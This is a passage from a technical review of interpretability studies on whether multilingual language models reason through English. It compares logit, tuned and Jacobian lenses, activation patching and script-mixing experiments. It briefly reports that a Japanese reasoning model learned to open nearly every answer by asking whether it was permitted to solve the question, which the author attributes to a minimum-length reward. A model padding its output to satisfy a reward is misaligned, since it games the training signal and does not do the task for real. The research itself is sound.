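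The choice of token could produce much of this similarity. The tracked token is the first token of the number, which is identical in every language. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so for the answer 64 the lens tracks "6". When the model is about to write any number, all ten digits may rise to the top of a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. The "6" could then climb from rank 50,000 to somewhere in the top ten before the model has worked out any of the problem. The curve would look the same in Thai and in English because the models have to write a digit at that point in both languages.

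It helps to rank the correct digit only against the other nine, just as it helps to compare the answer letters with one another in Olmo. If the ranking contained no information about the answer, the correct digit's average rank would be 5.5.

The accuracy gap between languages also gives reason to doubt that the curves track the solution closely. Over all the cuts, the 32B model is about twice as accurate on MGSM in English as in Swahili. If the rank curve measured progress toward the right number, it should look clearly worse in Swahili.

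Having the model answer with an option's text instead of a digit would be a harder test of a shared route. Even if the model solved a question the same way in Portuguese and Khmer, the curves could differ because the text has different tokens in each language, some easier to predict than others. The model would also have to switch into the answer's language in the late layers, which a digit doesn't require.

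A number, like an answer letter, can show when an answer emerges but not in which language. The rank curves therefore don't conflict with Lim and colleagues' finding that larger models favor the native wording.

### Closeness to English

To see whether English played a role, Liu and colleagues compared hidden states directly. After each cut, they took the state at the last token of the visible reasoning and calculated its cosine similarity to the state for the English version of the problem. Languages with plenty of training text were closest to English, including Chinese and Russian, which don't use the Latin alphabet. Japanese and Telugu were further away.

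Liu and colleagues also separated the problems the model solved from those it didn't. In German, the states were almost as close to English on the unsolved problems as on the solved ones. In Thai, they were closer to English on the solved problems. In Swahili, they were far from English in both cases and relatively close to the other languages. The researchers conclude that well-resourced languages follow a path centered on English, while Swahili has a more independent subspace.

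The German result also means that a state can be close to English without leading to the right answer, as in the patching study of Llama 3.1 8B.

The comparison is imperfect because the German and English texts are separate solutions, so after 40% of the sentences one may be further along than the other. Each cut also falls at the end of a sentence, where the last token is often a punctuation mark, and two full stops may have similar states whatever came before them. Punctuation can't explain all of the similarity, since Chinese and Japanese use the same full stop but differ in how close their states are to the English ones. A comparison with other English problems, like the one Ravisankar and colleagues made for Belebele passages, would help here too.

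### The first token of Japanese reasoning

Liu and colleagues used an opening sentence to keep each model reasoning in the language of the problem. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, instead trained a model to reason in Japanese and used the logit lens to see what had changed. Jinnai started with a version of Swallow based on Qwen3 8B and further trained on Japanese text, then produced CAT-Thinking through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and reasoning in Japanese.

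CAT-Thinking reasoned in Japanese on every benchmark, even when the question was in English. On the Japanese version of GPQA, a larger set of the graduate-level science questions, Swallow used at least some Japanese in 73% of its reasoning texts and the original Qwen3 in 34%. The same kind of reward failed when Jinnai applied it directly to Qwen3, with only 6 of 192 reasoning texts containing any Japanese after 15,000 training steps. Switching to Japanese hurt performance, since CAT-Thinking did worse than Swallow and the original Qwen3 on the Japanese versions of GPQA and of a mathematics benchmark.

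Jinnai applied the lens to the first token of the reasoning and measured how far the five highest-ranked tokens leaned away from English, on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompts came from GPQA in both languages, AIME 2026 and HumanEval (programming tasks). Qwen3 shifted to English earlier in the network than the other two models. The table shows CAT-Thinking's value minus Swallow's, so a positive number means CAT-Thinking leaned further from English.

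| Benchmark | Middle layers | Last six layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, English | −0.10 | +0.44 |
| GPQA, Japanese | −0.05 | +0.57 |
| AIME 2026 | +0.02 | +0.34 |
| HumanEval | +0.03 | +0.55 |

By these figures, training the model to reason in Japanese changed the last layers far more than the middle ones. This fits the Layer Swap experiment, in which later layers controlled the language of the reasoning.

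However, the measure can't tell Japanese from Chinese. The two languages share many characters, and a token such as 数学 (mathematics) could belong to either, so Jinnai could count only English and non-English tokens. When Jinnai inspected examples by hand, CAT-Thinking's tokens seemed to be mostly Japanese from the early layers on, while Swallow and Qwen3 had many Chinese ones. The middle layers may therefore have moved from Chinese to Japanese without changing the figures in the table. Counting only tokens in hiragana or katakana, which only Japanese uses, would give a minimum for the Japanese share, and adding all tokens in shared characters would give a maximum.

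Reading the lens at the first token is a bigger problem. On GPQA, 99.6% of CAT-Thinking's reasoning texts opened by asking whether the model was permitted to solve the question. Jinnai suspects that the model learned this phrase because the reward required a minimum length. At the first token, the lens therefore mostly shows the model preparing a stock opening. Readings from the middle of the reasoning, or from just before the answer letter, would be more useful for studying how the model answers the question.

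### Scripts in the text and in the layers

Reasoning models often mix several languages when nobody controls which one they use. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) compares the mix in the written text with the mix in the hidden layers. The experiment used logic puzzles with two to eight characters, some of whom always tell the truth while the others always lie. At each layer, the researchers recorded the script of the lens's top token. A token's script is easier to identify than its language, but English and French both use Latin script.

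In R1-70B, which DeepSeek made from Llama 3.3, Hindi puzzles produced mostly Latin-script tokens through the hidden layers. Devanagari, the script of Hindi, appeared only in the final layers. As the puzzles got harder, the share of Latin script rose and that of Devanagari fell, in the layers and in the written reasoning. For Hindi and Arabic in three models, script shares in the layers correlated with those in the written reasoning at 0.72 to 0.996 across difficulty levels.

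These correlations are weaker evidence of a causal link than they seem. The puzzles have two to eight characters, so there are at most seven difficulty levels, and any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly whether or not one influences the other. A better test would check whether, among puzzles of the same size, more Latin script in the hidden layers goes with more Latin script in the text.

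The researchers also made the models reason in a chosen script by blocking every token outside it until the reasoning was finished. Reasoning in Latin script raised the models' accuracy on Hindi puzzles by 44% to 115% in relative terms, and also raised it on Arabic and Japanese puzzles. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, the models did best when they reasoned in the language's usual script.

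This is causal evidence that the script of the reasoning matters, but it doesn't show that the hidden layers work in English. Writing in Latin script changes the input tokens for every later pass, and the model has been trained on more reasoning in that script. Mixing languages can help even when a model handles both well. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models solved more problems on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, when they could switch between English and Chinese than when they had to stay in one language.

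## Testing the lens against other readings of the same layers

Most of the traces so far rely on the assumption that a model represents a word such as "hiding" in much the same way at layer 20 as at the final layer. The shared residual stream favors some continuity, but the direction that represents each word can still change between layers.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and the unembedding matrix takes the logit for "hiding" from the first and the logit for "flight" from the second. The middle layers store the idea of hiding in the second coordinate, and later layers move it to the first, so the state starts as (0, 1) and ends as (1, 0). The model outputs "hiding", but the logit lens gives "flight" in the middle layers. This kind of drift can produce a clear but wrong reading as well as noise.

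The logit lens could also distort comparisons between languages. If the direction for "Esconderijos" changes more between layer 20 and the final layer than the direction for "Hiding spaces" does, the native-to-English log ratio will be too low at layer 20 and will then rise in the later layers, even if the balance between the two languages never changes.

### A lens that skips ahead

The tuned lens corrects for drift with a linear map $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

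$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U (A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Researchers fit the tuned lens on ordinary text so that its reading at layer $\ell$ matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It therefore forecasts the output well, but Barez and colleagues point out that the fitted map can hide the intermediate steps.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports this fault in the company's own model Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt leads to the answer "red" through the intermediate step "Mars". The logit lens gave only meaningless fragments until about 58% of the way through the network, but then showed "Mars" followed by "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards, with "Mars" lower in the ranking, if it appeared at all.

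In the first third of the network, the map $A_\ell$ was close to the identity, so nearly all of the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$. Since $b_\ell$ is the same for every input, that improvement reflected which tokens are likely in general rather than the particular prompt.

The tuned lens could hide the step between choosing an option and labelling it on a multiple-choice question. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B represented the chosen option's position in the list before they represented its letter. The second option is labelled B in most texts, so a tuned lens could learn to turn "second option" into B several layers before the model does. Labelling the options Q, Z, R and X would expose this error, because the lens would show B even though the prompt doesn't contain that label.

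### Following a small change through to the output

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, measures what the later layers do with a state instead of fitting a map to the model's predictions. The final hidden state is the state at layer $\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, and those additions themselves depend on $h_\ell$. Differentiating the sum shows how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final state at the same position:

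$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_\ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

The identity matrix $I$ carries the change forward as it is. The other term is the response of the later layers, which may strengthen, cancel or redirect the change. A matrix of derivatives like this is called a Jacobian.

A change at one position can also affect later positions, because attention carries information forward. Gurnee and colleagues therefore calculated the Jacobian from each position $t$ to every position $t'$ from there on, and averaged over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

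$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right], \quad t' \geq t$$

The average leaves out effects that are peculiar to one passage and keeps what a state tends to make the model say across many contexts. To read a hidden state, they apply this matrix and then the usual final operations:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Setting $J_\ell = I$ gives back the formula for the logit lens. The logit lens therefore ignores both the response of the later layers and any effect on later positions. In the example with two coordinates, the later layers add the second coordinate to the first and then clear the second, so

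$$J h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the Jacobian lens correctly reads "hiding". In a real model the later layers are not linear, and the average can be a poor description of any one prompt.

### Finding the steps between question and answer

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that neither the prompt nor the answer contains. One set was multilingual, and others involved arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. They checked how high each lens ranked the unstated concept at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on questions with two factual steps and substantial on the multilingual prompts. The tuned lens did worst overall and found almost none of the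 concepts on two sets.

On the two-step questions, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction for the missing concept also disturbed the model's output about twice as much as deleting the logit lens's direction for that concept.

Part of this advantage may have little to do with drift. Neel Nanda concludes from the team's comparison of several variants that a Jacobian lens limited to the current position is only slightly better than the logit lens. If so, most of the gain comes from including later positions, where the model might write out the concept.

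An attempt to replicate the advantage on GPT-2 failed. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model was about to output, in the versions with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. Averaging over more text did not change the result.

This contradicts Gurnee and colleagues less than it seems to, because they also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. But in GPT-2 it was also worse at predicting the few tokens after that, which is harder to explain because the lens includes effects on later positions. Neither test checked whether the lens could find an intermediate step that the model doesn't write out, such as Mars, and models this small may rarely compute one. Even so, the lens may not have the advantage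 in a small open model that it had in Claude.

In Sonnet 4.5, none of the lenses gave meaningful readings in the first third of the network. From about 38% to 58% of the depth, the Jacobian lens began to find concepts that the logit lens mostly missed, and from about 62% the two lenses converged. The native wording overtook the English at 48% of the depth in Gemma 2 27B and at 14% in Qwen 2.5 7B. If these models resemble Sonnet, both crossovers lie where the logit lens is least reliable. The crossover in Qwen 2.5 32B, at 63%, is more reliable.

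Gurnee and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could repeat the traces with the Jacobian lens, but this would not remove every advantage of English. The lens has one vector per token and cannot identify a concept whose name takes several tokens, so for "photosynthesis" it found only the fragment "phot". Khmer words split into more tokens than English words, which makes an English name easier to find even when the concept belongs to neither language. The lens also uses a matrix averaged over passages of text, and a matrix calculated on English passages may poorly describe what the later layers do with a Khmer prompt. Comparing it with a second matrix calculated on Khmer text would show any difference.

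### English words that change a Chinese answer

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to edit hidden states. Each token has a Jacobian lens vector, the direction in the hidden state that promotes that token. They measured how much of two such vectors a state contained, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time.

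One of their examples asks in Chinese for the opposite of 小 (small). Sonnet answers 大 (big), and its middle layers contain the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the English words for "long" and "longer", the output changed to 长 (long). This goes further than the finding that English words rank highly in Llama 2's middle layers, because here a change along English directions altered a Chinese answer.

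However, the model may not need the English words themselves. The vectors for "big" and 大 may be similar, since they promote words with the same meaning. Swapping "big" for "long" would then also swap some of 大 for 长. To separate these possibilities, researchers could remove from the English vectors whatever they share with the Chinese ones and repeat the swap.

Another experiment used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" throughout the accompanying question.

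| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

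"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, but only some of the answers depended on it. The model could write Spanish, and detect a French sentence in the middle of it, without using the direction for "Spanish". A token's high rank in the lens therefore doesn't show whether the answer depends on it.

### Multiple choice without the readable words

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the readable concepts. At each position, across a range of layers, they found the ten most active Jacobian lens vectors and deleted the state's component along each. In the strongest of three versions, Sonnet's accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to almost zero.

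The same treatment made almost no difference to Sonnet's performance on MMLU. Sonnet also did about as well as before at extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and finding the odd one out. It did far worse at translation, analogies, summaries and trivia questions without options, falling well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on grade-school math problems dropped much less when it could write out its reasoning.

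If Sonnet can choose the right letter without the words that rank highest in its middle layers, those words may accompany the choice without contributing to it. This is the most serious problem for any attempt to follow multiple-choice reasoning through vocabulary tokens. In a Portuguese run of the insect question, for example, "hiding spaces" could rise in the ranking and latent accuracy could be well above chance even if the model reached B by another route.

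The hidden state has plenty of room for such a route. The combination of Jacobian lens vectors that best described a state never accounted for more than 10% of its variance beyond what random directions could explain. The rest might contain, for example, the correct option's position in the list. Chinchilla's "correct letter" attention heads use this information, which need not resemble any word.

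The experiment doesn't show that the letters are unimportant. The researchers spared the untreated model's ten most probable output tokens so that they wouldn't simply prevent it from giving its answer. After a multiple-choice question, these tokens would normally include A, B, C and D. A lens trace of the letters in the last layers could therefore still follow something the model uses. The result matters much more for the words in the middle layers, on which the log ratio is based.

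MMLU accuracy may also have held up because of the questions' content. Many of them require one fact or a comparison between options, whereas every two-step question requires the model to find a concept and then use it. Adding four options to the question about the spider's legs would show whether the options or the content matters. If accuracy stayed high under the same treatment, the options would be letting the model answer without the missing concept. If accuracy collapsed, MMLU's resistance would have more to do with its content, and a lens could still be informative on harder multiple-choice questions.

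The benchmark was in English, too. The damage to translation suggests that the readable directions may matter more when a model has to connect two languages, as it might when it uses knowledge from English text to answer a question in Yoruba. Applying the treatment to mMMLU would test this. A large drop in accuracy in Yoruba and a small one in English would be good evidence that the words in the middle layers help the model use knowledge from one language in another. Similar small drops in both would make it hard to argue that the model answers Yoruba questions through English words.

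### Longer vectors for English tokens

Even where the readable words matter, English ones could rank higher for a trivial reason. Nanda suggests that their vectors in the unembedding matrix may simply be longer, perhaps because English tokens are more common. The logit of a token depends on the length of its vector $u_t$ as well as on how well the state $h$, after normalisation, lines up with it:

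$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \lVert u_t \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos(u_t, h)$$

Suppose the state has length 50 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with both "flower" and 花. If the vector for "flower" has length 1.2 and the one for 花 has length 1, the logits are 12 and 10, respectively. The lens then makes "flower" about seven times as probable as 花, although the state is equally close to both words.

Length also affects which tokens rank highest by chance. If a state were unrelated to any word, the logits would scatter around zero, and those of tokens with longer vectors would scatter more widely. If the standard deviation were 1.2 for English tokens and 1 for Chinese ones, an English token would be 4.6 times as likely to have a logit above 3. A study that looked only at the few highest-ranked tokens would then find mostly English ones.

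Ranking tokens by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, would show whether English leads in the middle layers because the hidden states are closer to English or because of the lengths of the unembedding vectors. Lim and colleagues' log ratio needs the same correction for length, as do the rows of $W_U J_\ell$ in the Jacobian lens.

Each vector has the same length at every layer, so length alone can't explain why English rises and then falls as a model produces a Chinese word. Length could still determine which language ranks higher when the hidden state is about equally close to both. The Japanese models don't rule out an effect of length, because more Japanese in the training text might have lengthened the Japanese vectors as well as moved the hidden states toward them.

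### An English default before the content

Patching measures the model's final output, so it offers a check that doesn't depend on how tokens rank in the middle layers. Qian and Scherrer used it alongside the logit lens to find when a model settles on a language. For their translation tests, they chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and patched the state from the successful prompt into the failing one.

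In Gemma 3 4B, copying a state from a prompt that asked for English had little effect before layer 15. By layer 16 it switched most outputs to English, whichever sentence the state came from. The source sentence made a difference only from layer 17, where the Belebele answers had also begun to transfer. When the successful prompt asked for a language such as Hindi or Chinese, the output mostly did not switch until layers 22 to 24, and it switched less often. The same order appeared in two other models.

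| Model | Layers | English | Content | Specific other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

English appears only one layer before the content, and in Llama the switch happens gradually over layers 10 to 13, so the two stages are not sharply separate there. The finding that other languages appear much later is stronger.

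In Gemma, the logit lens agreed closely with patching on when each script appears. When the model translated from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, tokens in Latin script held about 50% of the probability up to layer 15, then rose to 56% at layer 16, 81% at layer 17 and 94% at layer 19. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at 10% or less through layer 23, jumped to 38% at layer 24 and reached 97% by layer 33. When the target was Chinese, the share of Chinese characters also rose at layer 24.

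English words appeared later in the lens than in the patching results. In the Nynorsk translations, words such as "the" and "of" had about 1% of the probability at layer 16, peaked at 47% at layer 22 and fell to 3% by layer 33. Because of this rise and fall, Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as a default toward English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script rather than a commitment to the requested language.

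The lens and patching each leave a gap in this argument. The patched states that produced English came from prompts for English output, so the same result would appear if the model settles on its output language sooner when that language is English. The lens readings do show English in prompts for output in other languages, but the source text was in English, and the model might have been about to copy its first word. Reading the lens during a translation from Chinese into Russian would remove the English source text. If "the" and "of" still peaked in the middle layers, the case for English as a default would be much stronger.

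Function words rarely appeared in English first in Llama and Aya, which is an argument against literal translation. The 47% peak also complicates that argument, because these words were prominent in Gemma 3, at least at the start of a translation from English.

Even when the readings agree on timing, a signal in the lens may not affect the output from the position where it appears. From layer 24, the lens could distinguish Nynorsk from Swedish by the letters that only one of them uses. In a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features, fifty features accounted for more than 90% of the difference. Yet copying the whole state at that layer changed the language in only 6% or 7% of cases, compared with up to 3% without patching. The choice between the two languages may depend on information at other positions, which later layers can still use.

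The early default could also explain a log ratio below zero on multiple-choice questions. Gemma's final position can lean toward English before it contains anything specific to the question, so English wording may score higher even if the model has not begun to form an answer. Averaging the hidden states of all the Portuguese Belebele questions at a given layer would keep this leaning but blur the differences between questions. If the average state favored the first tokens of the English options as strongly as the separate states did, the log ratio at that layer would mostly measure the default. Latent accuracy is less affected because it compares options within one language.
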